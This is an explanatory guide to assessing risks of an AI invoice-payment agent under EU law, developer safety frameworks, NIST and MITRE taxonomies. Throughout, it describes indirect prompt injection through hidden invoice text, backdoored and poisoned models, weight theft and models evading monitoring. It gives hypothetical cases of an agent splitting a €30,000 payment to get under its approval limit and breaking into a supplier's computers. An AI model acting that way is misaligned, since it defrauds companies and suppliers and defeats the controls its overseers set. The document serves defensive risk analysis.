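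Companies may still give the two duties to different departments. The compliance team might record that a clerk could get an unfairly low ranking, and estimate the likelihood from how often the agent misreads documents. The security team might record prompt injection without mentioning that it could affect the clerk's ranking. Neither team would have estimated the likelihood of an unfair ranking from all causes combined.

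It is better to start from the harm and list the causes under it, as in this example:

| Why a clerk gets an unfair result | Under Article 9 | Under Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads her initials and gives her a colleague's errors. | Risk in intended use | Resilience to errors and faults |
| A manager uses the promotion ranking to choose whom to dismiss. | Foreseeable misuse | Little direct application |
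| A colleague hides instructions in a scanned invoice. | Risk in intended use | Security, if an employee counts as an unauthorised third party |
| An outsider tampers with the data used to train the agent. | Risk in intended use | Security, as data poisoning |

A single assessment also helps to catch safeguards that reduce one cause and worsen another, which a security team looking only at attacks would miss. For example, the company could defend against hidden instructions by deleting all text outside the expected boxes on an invoice. That might also delete a note in which the supplier admits its own mistake, and the agent would then blame the clerk.

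### Dates and standards

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for the listed uses, but the EU postponed it through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the package took effect on 27 July 2026 and set new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including the ranking of clerks, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

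A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request, will be legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting separate standards for risk management (prEN 18228) and cybersecurity (prEN 18282). The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, so an assessor should check there before claiming it. Following ISO/IEC 23894 does not give a provider this presumption.

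Because the drafts are separate, a provider could follow each correctly and still end up with two risk lists that don't match, which is another reason to keep a single register.

### Article 55 and the makers of large models

The Act has different rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm that spreads widely through the EU. If the invoice company rents such a model, the model's developer must follow these rules.

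Article 55 requires that developer to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks and their sources, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

This splits attacks much as Articles 9 and 15 do. A terrorist who asks the model for help with a weapon is a source of systemic risk, while a thief who copies the model's weights is mainly a cybersecurity problem. But the thief may also remove the safeguards and sell the model to the terrorist. So if the assessment of weapons risk assumes the weights are safe, it depends on the security assessment being right.

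Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine these developers from 2 August 2026. The invoice company benefits only indirectly, because a developer can meet all four duties without testing whether its model would pay a doctored invoice.

### How the Code of Practice lists sources of risk

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail of Article 55. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply. The Dutch law firm AKD's guide, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that two of the Code's three chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models and the third is only for those with duties under Article 55. That third chapter, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build from them.

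Developers who sign up always have to assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for other systemic risks and examine where each one might come from. The *Safety and Security Chapter* groups the sources under three headings:

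- Capabilities are what the model can do. BCLP, another law firm, gives offensive hacking and evading human oversight as examples.
- Propensities are what the model tends to do, such as acting against its users' intentions, breaking the law or giving unreliable results.
- Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do. The Code adds other sources to this group, among them the model's access to tools, the amount of human oversight and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

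Attackers appear in the third group, in an entry on the balance between offence and defence. The entry includes the number of malicious actors who might misuse the model, their capabilities and their motives. The last two are close to the capability and intent that assessors rate under NIST's guide, though the Code has no five-level scale for them.

The headings also fit the invoice agent. Reading instructions in an email is a capability, following them too readily is a propensity, and access to the bank is an affordance. A fraudster needs all three, so the company can stop the fraud by removing one. It probably can't change the rented model's propensities, but it can limit the agent's access to the bank. Limiting access would also reduce the damage when the agent misreads a total with no fraudster involved.

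The Code requires each developer to set a security goal that names the threat actors it intends to protect against. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the developer expects. The goal therefore has to cover government hackers only if the developer expects them. A developer that leaves them out should at least explain why it doesn't expect them.

The Code's security appendix counts a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages the developer's work as an insider threat, alongside dishonest employees. Elsewhere, the Code treats a model's tendency to act against human intentions as a propensity. The same behaviour can therefore appear both as a source of systemic risk and as a security threat, and a developer that adds up its entries will count it twice.

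### How OpenAI separates users, models and thieves

OpenAI publishes two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under the EU Code and a Californian law. Its threshold is lower and includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses.

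OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has separate safeguards against malicious users and against a "misaligned model", one that causes the harm by itself. A third set of controls protects the model against theft and other security threats from inside or outside the company. The requirements depend on the model's capabilities. Models at the "High" level in biology and chemistry need security controls, plus safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use them. Models at the "High" level in cybersecurity need both, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI. The framework adds this requirement because a model good at hacking might get past the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

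OpenAI also uses different evidence for malicious users and misaligned models. For malicious users, it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to approximate what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and measures how often red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) succeed with a given amount of resources. For a misaligned model, red-teamers can train a hostile agent or pretend to be one, to see whether the monitoring catches it. Because this second test assumes that the model misbehaves, it shows how well the safeguards would work in that case but doesn't measure how likely the misbehavior is.

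OpenAI puts an attacker's takeover of a working model under its misaligned-model heading, which includes harm from "subversion by an adversary". The fraudster whose hidden text redirects a payment would therefore be grouped with the agent's own misbehaviour, whereas the AI Act would put him under cybersecurity. OpenAI's grouping makes sense for choosing safeguards, since limits on what the agent can do work whether the harmful action starts with an attacker or with the agent. It is less helpful for estimating likelihood, because a fraudster will try again with better text after his first attempt fails.

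### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Before the 2026 rewrite, the policy had one standard for misuse of the released model and another for theft of its weights.

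Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety framework in February. The new policy relies on a published roadmap of safety goals and on regular risk reports. The roadmap has separate areas for safeguards, security and alignment, which correspond roughly to misuse, theft and the model's own misbehaviour. The areas overlap in places. For example, one announced goal was to search records of Anthropic's development work for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

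The policy has changed several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the risk reports and has a section on external review of them.

Anthropic's goal on misuse shows how the choice of attacker affects what a test can show. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the company had tested its safeguards partly by paying outsiders to find ways around them. Anthropic worried that this would not represent more sophisticated attackers, including state-sponsored teams, so it set out to build an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined. It reported reaching the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties on biological weapons. The comparison is useful evidence about that kind of misuse, but it does not show that a state-sponsored team would fail, and it does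 not test whether anyone could steal the model's weights.

Anthropic's older rules also show why an assessor should ask what a developer means by "insider". In 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard that then applied to its most capable models. These were people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request more access. A company could therefore truthfully claim to protect against insiders without protecting against those best placed to steal a model.

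The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has separate capability levels for misuse, misalignment and models that could speed up AI research. The misuse levels cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The misalignment levels, which Google DeepMind calls exploratory, cover whether a model could understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. The framework also recommends protection against theft across the other groups, with stronger security for more dangerous capabilities.

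| Developer | Misuse by others | Theft of the weights | The model's own misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Safeguards against malicious users | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model, including one that an attacker has subverted |
| **Anthropic** | Safeguards area of the roadmap | Security area | Alignment area; some monitoring of AI "insiders" |
| **Google DeepMind** | Capability levels for misuse | Security levels tied to capability | Exploratory levels for misalignment |

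### What OpenAI changed after August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some training and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its *Preparedness Framework* but did not replace it.

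The post organises OpenAI's protections around monitoring, alignment and security. The meaning of "security" has changed since the 2025 framework, in which security controls mainly kept adversaries away from the model and restrictions on the model itself came under misalignment. In August, OpenAI described security as limiting what AI systems can access or affect. An assessor who compares OpenAI's security measures from before and after the summer may therefore be comparing protections against adversaries with restrictions on the model.

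The new monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever the reason for a model's misbehaviour. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is sensible in an emergency, when there is no time to find out whether an attacker is involved. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

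On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The post describes Astra's safeguards under separate headings for cyber abuse and for alignment and monitoring.

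Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring a safety case before any relevant frontier training run could continue. A safety case is a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for these. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it could move to outside users. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring early on, when it is less sure how the model will behave.

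OpenAI's published rules are now spread across the 2025 framework and several posts. Anyone who cites the *Preparedness Framework* in an assessment should give the version and also check the posts. OpenAI still uses the old levels. In November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had rated another new model "Critical".

### Whether the frameworks weigh one risk against another

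None of the three developers has published a formula for weighing misuse against theft or misbehaviour. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI comes close to providing the inputs for one by estimating the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, though not yet for manipulation. But each category of risk has its own tiers. Tier 2 for cyber offence describes a model that makes attacks much easier for small organisations, while Tier 2 for loss of control describes one that matches a human expert and can reliably evade detection. Nothing in the framework suggests that the two are equally dangerous. Anthropic's risk reports are meant to assess the overall level of risk, which involves weighing different threats by judgement rather than by a fixed rule.

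Developers can manage without a formula because they use their frameworks mainly to decide whether to go ahead. If the risk from misuse is unacceptable, a good result on misalignment doesn't make the model safe to release. The invoice company, by contrast, may be able to afford only fraud detection or better error checking this year, and it can't decide which to buy by passing or failing each risk separately.

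The developers' thresholds don't help with that choice either. When the agent splits a €30,000 payment to get around its limit, it is evading a user's controls, which is part of how OpenAI defines loss of control. But the harm is tens of thousands of times smaller than the $1 billion threshold, so the company has to set its own thresholds even if it uses the developers' categories.

### An attack that causes a malfunction

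The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on jobs and human autonomy, so "systemic" means something different here than in the AI Act.

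Suppose a fraudster hides text in an invoice that makes the agent send him €19,000. This is a malicious attack, but most of what the report calls malicious use is misuse. The payment also resembles a malfunction, because the agent's owner never wanted it, but the agent would have paid the right account without the hidden text.

Either category alone would lead the company to the wrong safeguards. Developers often deal with malicious users by refusing their requests or closing their accounts, but the fraudster has no account with the company and only needs to send an email. Developers usually look for malfunctions by testing the agent on a large sample of ordinary invoices, and the agent could process all of them correctly because none contains hidden instructions. The company needs to test it on invoices designed to fool it.

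This is a minor fault in the report, which Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers rather than companies filling in risk registers. A company can still use the report's categories to check that its register isn't missing a whole area. But for each entry, it should record what went wrong in the system as well as whether the harm was intended. The doctored invoice then counts as both a deliberate attack and a failure to tell data from instructions, and the company can look for safeguards against both.

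## Identifying attacks and internal failures in one exercise

One team can look for attacks and internal failures in the same exercise. For the invoice agent, the team needs an engineer who knows how the agent works, someone from security, a clerk who handles the unusual cases, and someone who deals with the suppliers. At this stage they only have to find what could go wrong, and can rank it later.

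The exercise has six steps:

1. List the losses that matter.
2. Draw the system, including everything the agent reads and everything it can do.
3. For each loss, work out how it could come about by accident.
4. For each loss, work out how someone could bring it about on purpose.
5. Check the results against published catalogues of AI risks.
6. Write the scenarios down in pairs, with the weakness that each pair shares.

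### Starting with the losses

Starting with losses keeps the work manageable. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024, but an invoice agent can hurt the company or its suppliers in only a few ways. It can send money to the wrong account, pay too much, pay late, reveal confidential details or exceed its authority. The company may also be unable to reconstruct what it paid and why.

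The team should describe each loss without hinting at the cause. If it writes "fraudulent payment", it may overlook the possibility that a clerk mistypes an account number. "Money goes to an account that isn't the supplier's" covers both fraud and typing errors. The list should also include losses to other people, such as suppliers.

Leveson (2020), a safety engineer at MIT, proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security. She warns that neither is the same as reliability. An agent that pays every invoice within a minute of receiving it is very reliable, but it is not secure, because it would also pay fraudulent invoices.

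### Finding the accidents

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an old engineering method in which a team goes through a system part by part and writes down how each part could fail, what might cause the failure and what would happen next. For example, when the agent reads the total on an invoice, it could pick the wrong number, find no number, or pick the right number but the wrong currency. A new invoice layout might cause it to pick the wrong number, and the company would then overpay.

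FMEA works well for misreadings, but it can miss accidents in which no part fails. Suppose the agent copies a supplier's bank details from the database at nine o'clock, the clerk correctly updates the database at ten, and the agent pays at eleven using its old copy. The money goes to a closed account, although the database, the clerk and the agent all worked as designed.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better at finding this kind of problem. The team draws who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. In this case, the finance manager sets the limits, the clerk approves odd cases, the agent orders payments and the bank carries them out. For each action, the team then considers four ways it could be unsafe:

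- The agent pays when it shouldn't, such as for goods that never arrived.
- The agent doesn't pay when it should.
- The agent pays too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as before the clerk has confirmed a supplier's new account.
- The agent stops too soon or carries on too long, such as by paying a monthly charge after the contract has ended.

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. Often the controller has inaccurate information about what it controls, like the agent with its out-of-date copy of the bank details.

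STPA's developers report that it finds the scenarios that FMEA and similar methods find, plus many in which no component fails, and that it seems to take less work. They are not neutral, and they first made these claims long before companies had AI agents that could make payments. It would be sensible to use STPA for the agent's actions and FMEA for the steps where the model reads or copies something, because a language model can easily get those steps wrong by itself.

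### Adding deliberate causes with STPA-Sec

STPA-Sec is a version of STPA that covers security. The team lists the same losses, draws the same diagram and finds the same unsafe actions as in STPA, but in the last step it looks for deliberate causes as well as accidental ones.

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) shifts attention from the threat to the system structure that allows the vulnerable state. If the agent pays before the clerk has confirmed a new account, a fraudster could exploit this by sending new bank details and an invoice in the same email. A supplier's bookkeeper could cause the same loss by mistyping her company's account number. The company can protect itself against both by preventing the agent from paying unconfirmed accounts, without knowing anything about the fraudster.

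Teams can extend FMEA in a similar way. *A unified versus integrated approach*, part of a Packt engineering book, describes a "unified" analysis that adds malicious causes to the FMEA form. *SAFE and Secure* presents a method that separates the immediate effect of an error from its cause. For the invoice agent, "a wrong account number reaches the payment step" would be one effect with several possible causes, including a typing error, hidden text and a tampered database. The team then only has to work out once what happens after the wrong number arrives.

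There is less evidence for STPA-Sec than for STPA. When its developers described it over a decade ago, they had promising case studies but had not finished a formal comparison with red teams using older methods. A team using STPA-Sec can also list only the attacks it knows are possible. People who have never heard of prompt injection will probably think of forged letterheads and stolen passwords instead, so the team needs some knowledge of who might attack and how.

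### Who might attack, and what they control

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, or the documents and web pages that the model reads while it is running. An attacker may also only be able to send the model questions and see its answers. Profiling threat actors by what they control is practical because the company can usually work this out even if it knows little about their motives.

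| Threat actor | What they might want | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| **A stranger with the company's invoice address** | A payment | The emails and attachments he sends |
| **A dishonest supplier** | Payment for more than it delivered | Its invoices, and the chance to learn from each one that the agent accepts or rejects |
| **A clerk or database administrator** | Money, or a way to hide a mistake | Supplier records, approvals and perhaps the agent's instructions |
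| **A contractor who labels training examples** | A share of an accomplice's false invoices | Training data |
| **Someone who publishes a model for others to use** | A way into the companies that use it | The model |
| **An extortionist** | A ransom for letting payments resume | The emails he sends, and how many |

The profile should also cover what each person knows. An attacker may know little or nothing about the system's internals (a black-box attack) or everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design (a white-box attack). Most real attackers probably fall in between. For instance, a former employee may know the agent's instructions and its €20,000 limit but not the model's weights.

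Assuming that attackers know a lot is safer. Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. Hidden information can also leak; for example, in one set of tests they cite, a few fixed questions extracted over 60% of the hidden instructions from certain models. If a scenario is harmless only because a supplier doesn't know the agent's instructions, the team should keep it on the list.

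### Going through the life cycle

The team can now use Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy to examine each stage of the agent's life, from its training data to the tools it uses. At each stage, the team should consider four goals an attacker might have: to stop the system working, to make it do the wrong thing, to get private information, or to get around restrictions on its use. A company with a payment agent will naturally think of theft first, but going through all four goals should also bring the extortionist to mind.

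The agent's training data may come from inside or outside the company. If the company trains the agent further on its own past invoices, whoever labels them can teach it to accept false ones. The model's developer probably used text from all over the internet, which the company can't inspect. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages, so an attacker may be able to buy an expired domain and replace the pages on it.

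The model is also part of the supply chain. Backdoors in a model can survive both additional safety training and further training by the company that adopts it, so the company shouldn't assume that training a downloaded model on its own invoices will remove them. An attacker can also prepare a model that seems harmless at full size but behaves harmfully once it is compressed to run on cheaper hardware, so the company should test the version it will use.

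Once the agent is running, its biggest weakness is that the company's instructions and a stranger's invoice reach the model through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack through material like the invoice "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't interact with the model as a user. The attacker can hide instructions in a part of the document people don't see, encode them, or send the model to a web page with more instructions.

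The agent's tools determine what the extortionist can do next. He could have the agent forward suppliers' emails to him, or send his email to everyone in the address book, which would spread the attack to other companies' agents. He could also tell it to replace ordinary letters with lookalike characters that have different computer codes, so that other software rejects its text. He might use this to block payments without stealing anything.

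As the team walks through the life cycle, it will also find possible accidents, and it should write them down. For example, the contractor who could mislabel invoices on purpose could also mislabel them because he is tired.

Vassilev and colleagues don't cover flaws that cause trouble without an attacker, or ordinary hacking such as stealing a password. They also leave organisations to decide which risks to accept. A team that wants to turn their index of attacks into a checklist should check it against the chapters, because NIST's web page for their report lists an error on the page where the index begins.

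### Following an attack with MITRE ATLAS

*ATLAS* (2026) is a public database of how attackers target AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It lists 16 "tactics", which are an attacker's intermediate goals, with specific techniques for each. Many come from ordinary computer security, so ATLAS covers some of what the NIST taxonomy omits.

ATLAS is particularly useful for turning a one-line scenario into a sequence of steps. Suppose a fraudster reads on the company's engineering blog that an agent now pays its invoices (reconnaissance, in ATLAS's terms). He opens a bank account (resource development) and tests hidden instructions on a similar public model until they work (AI attack staging). Then he emails the invoice (initial access) and gets paid (impact). The company can't see what he does on his own computer, but it can decide how much to publish about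 the agent and delay first payments to new accounts.

An attacker can also gain access some other way first and then target the agent. In October 2025, MITRE added a tactic for moving from one system to another. MITRE notes that AI agents may be valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts, so someone who steals the clerk's password may go after the agent next.

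ATLAS labels the maturity of its techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), these labels describe the level of evidence behind a technique's use, and "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. The labels don't measure how likely an attack is. For example, reading a target's technical blogs takes only a browser, but it is labelled Feasible, as are techniques that need a laboratory.

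The list also changes quickly. MITRE (2026) reported in May that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases and that one project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The company should record which release it used and check newer ones when it reviews its register.

Because the invoice agent handles money, the team should also look at MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework. MITRE's *Blog Posts* page describes it as a model of how fraudsters behave, for fraud and cybersecurity teams. An inflated bill that involves no technical trick may fit this framework better than ATLAS.

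### Using catalogues to find gaps

Published catalogues of AI risks are most useful after the team has made its own list. If people start with a catalogue, they may spend the day discussing its entries and never get to the clerk's work.

Gipiškis and colleagues, working through the AI Standards Lab, designed their catalogue as a checklist for this stage of risk assessment. It puts attacks on models and the models' own failures in the same section, which suits a joint exercise, although cybersecurity has its own section. It also covers problems with the tests, which teams easily forget. For example, the company might test its agent on the invoices it used for training and get a misleadingly good result. The entries are in the public domain, so the company can copy them into its register. Many are mainly relevant to developers of large models, and Gipiškis and colleagues say the catalogue is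 not exhaustive.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into 24 subdomains. They suggest going through the subdomains during design reviews. Some, such as the welfare of AI systems, will take the invoice team a few seconds, but others may reveal a gap, such as overreliance by users or risks from several AI systems interacting. The documents covered an average of only eight subdomains, so a company that copies one published framework will probably miss many risks.

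Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by intent, with 35% intentional, 35% unintentional and the rest unclear or unspecified. The percentages count risks that the documents describe, and a risk that many authors discuss can appear many times, so the equal shares do not show that attacks and accidents are equally common. The repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity.

"Intentional" also has a wider meaning there than "attack", because it covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. If the company introduces the agent knowing that two clerks will lose their jobs, the job losses could count as intentional even though they don't result from an attack. A team that wants a list of attacks will have to separate them from the repository's other intentional risks.

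Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, offers seven dimensions instead of a long list:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI fails at its task or succeeds at something harmful
- entity: whether the risk comes from people, AI or both
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
- linearity: whether the harm follows a simple chain or comes from feedback and interaction
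- reach: whether it spreads to people outside the activity
- order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one

Chin developed these dimensions for catastrophes such as biological attacks, but they also work well as prompts for smaller systems. The team can take an existing scenario and change one dimension. If it starts with a duplicate invoice and changes "one agent" to "several", it might think of a supplier whose billing agent gets no reply and resends the invoice under a new number, so the company's agent pays it twice.

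Chin also points out that the term "threat modelling" implies a threat actor, which some AI risks don't have. The company might do better to call the meeting "risk identification", because engineers invited to "threat modelling" may reasonably assume that it won't cover misread totals.

### Eight pairs for the invoice agent

At the end, the team might have a list like this. Each row has an accident and an attack that lead to the same loss, and a weakness that contributes to both.

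| Loss | By accident | On purpose | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money goes to the wrong account** | A clerk mistypes a supplier's new account number. | A stranger hides text in an invoice that tells the agent to pay his account. | The agent can pay accounts that nobody has confirmed. |
| **The company pays too much** | The agent reads €1,840 as €18,400. | A supplier raises its totals slightly each month to see what the agent accepts. | Nobody compares the invoice with the order. |
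| **The company pays twice** | A supplier's billing agent resends an invoice under a new number. | A supplier renumbers old invoices and sends them again. | The agent recognises duplicates only by invoice number. |
| **Suppliers get their money late** | An update to the model changes how the agent writes dates, and the bank rejects its payments. | An extortionist's email makes the agent write characters that the bank rejects. | Nobody gets an alert, and there is no other way to pay. |
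| **Confidential details get out** | The agent answers one supplier with another supplier's statement. | Hidden text tells the agent to forward emails to an outsider. | The agent can read every supplier's file and email anyone. |
| **A large payment escapes approval** | The agent splits a €30,000 invoice into two payments. | An employee has a friendly supplier bill a €30,000 job as two invoices. | The limit applies to single payments, not to the whole job. |
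| **The agent accepts false invoices** | Staff approved some false invoices by mistake, and the company trained the agent on them. | A contractor labels an accomplice's invoices as genuine. | Nobody checks a sample of the training examples. |
| **The company can't trace a payment** | A software update overwrites a month of records. | An administrator pays herself and deletes the entry. | There is only one copy of the records, and administrators can change it. |

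The split payment is in the "accident" column because no person intended it, even though the agent did it to get around a limit. The team should describe exactly what the agent did, because "accident" alone would suggest something like a misreading.

The shared weakness is often the best place to start looking for safeguards, but fixing it may not work equally well against both causes. Comparing invoices with orders would easily catch the €18,400 misreading, but it might miss a supplier that adds 1% a month if the company allows small differences for postage. The team therefore has to test each safeguard against the attack and the accident separately.

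Not every loss needs both an attack and an accident. If the team can't think of a plausible attack that matches an accident, it should leave the cell empty and note that it looked for one. If it invents an attack, someone will later have to spend time estimating how likely that attack is.

### Common mistakes

A team can easily list only known attacks, especially if it works from a database. Filtering ATLAS for its best-documented techniques shortens the list but leaves out those attackers may try next. Vassilev and colleagues note that current defences don't stop every form of prompt injection, and that designers may want to assume it can succeed wherever a model reads untrusted material. The register could therefore include one general entry: "The agent follows a stranger's instructions, by whatever method." The company can then limit the damage without predicting the wording of the next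 attack.

Teams also tend to leave out insiders, partly because it is awkward to discuss how a colleague in the room might steal. It helps to discuss roles instead of people. The team can write down what a clerk, an administrator and an engineer could each do alone, and what would take two people. It should do the same for outside firms with inside access. Vassilev and colleagues mention research on backdoors that may be impossible to detect in a finished model, and conclude that if these prove practical, preventing insider threats throughout the supply chain will become more important. The invoice company can't vet its model developer's staff, but it can ask how the developer vets them.

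Letting the security and safety teams keep separate risk lists may be the most serious mistake. Packt warns that disconnected work on safety and security is inefficient and leads to a lot of rework. It can also hide contradictions. For example, the security team might treat fraud as under control because a clerk approves every payment, while the operations team has recorded on its own list that she has stopped reading the payments she approves. Comparing the two lists would show that the company has no working defence against fraud.

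## Classifying events that are part attack and part failure

Pairing each accident with an attack works well when the company is imagining what could go wrong. But after a real event, someone has to decide which it was, and some events, such as the payment of a doctored invoice, are both. The label often determines who investigates and what they look for.

### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and evaluate AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, but they must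 define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

The line between attack and failure depends on the word "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it, a definition that The Vanguard USA also reports. The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. So when a fraudster hijacks the invoice agent, the payment is not a control incident.

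The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system causes the problem, from cybersecurity incidents as US law defines them, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers. But control incidents don't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

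The invoice agent's split of a €30,000 payment fits this definition quite well. The payment limit was explicit, and the rule against getting around it was at least implicit. Whether €30,000 is "significant" is a matter of judgement, so the company should choose a threshold before an incident occurs. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices can also apply to companies that only use agents.

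### How NIST may divide its incident guidance

NIST's general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents is SP 800-61. The current revision is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. The October practices draw on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

NIST has been considering how to extend this guidance to AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, proposes two categories. "AI under attack" covers events in which an adversary compromises an AI system's security, such as prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of an AI system when nobody has compromised its security.

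This division is based on the role of the AI system, not on intent. A criminal getting a model's help with a biological weapon falls into the same category as a model inventing a fact, because the AI system is the source of the harm in both cases. Prompt injection is separate because the AI system is the target. The October definition instead excludes the criminal's case, because he told the model what to do, but could include an agent that breaks its limits on its own.

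Some events don't fit neatly into either of NIST's categories. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a presentation at the same workshop, Nelson (2026) noted that AI can also be a deceiver or a "force-multiplier", in either case for the attacker or the defender. If a chatbot writes a letter that fools a human clerk, no AI system is the target. Nelson places the deceiver role outside the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident.

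NIST has since published a report on the workshop. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A of SP 800-61 for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The plan has no deadlines. If NIST goes ahead, the invoice company may find the instructions for a doctored invoice in one part and those for a split payment in the other, although it would have to freeze the agent's access to the bank in both cases.

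### Five test cases

The table applies both schemes to five events at the invoice company.

| Event | Control incident? | NIST's proposed category |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt injection:** hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a stranger. | No, because an adversary directed the payment | AI under attack |
| **Backdoor:** a certain reference number makes a downloaded model approve a false invoice. | No, because the agencies treat the action as instructed | AI under attack |
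| **Insider:** an administrator changes the agent's instructions so that it pays her. | No, because she directed the payment | AI under attack, if she had no authority to make the change |
| **Misuse:** an employee has the agent send threatening payment demands to strangers. | No, because he directed the messages | Misuse or malfunction |
| **Unprompted attack:** the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to find a missing delivery note. | Yes, if the break-in is significant | Misuse or malfunction for the company; an ordinary cybersecurity incident for the supplier |

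Labeling the prompt injection case an "attack" is correct but incomplete, because the fraudster also relied on the model's failure to separate data from instructions. CyberScoop reports that some companies admit this problem may never be solved. An investigator who writes "attack" and looks only for the fraudster could miss that the company can change what the agent is allowed to do after someone fools it.

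An agent can also go further than its attacker asked. Suppose the hidden text demands €30,000, and the agent, without being told to, splits the sum to get under the limit. The fraudster directed only the payment. It seems fairest to treat the payment and the split as two actions, because blocking the fraudster would leave the agent just as likely to split the next large invoice.

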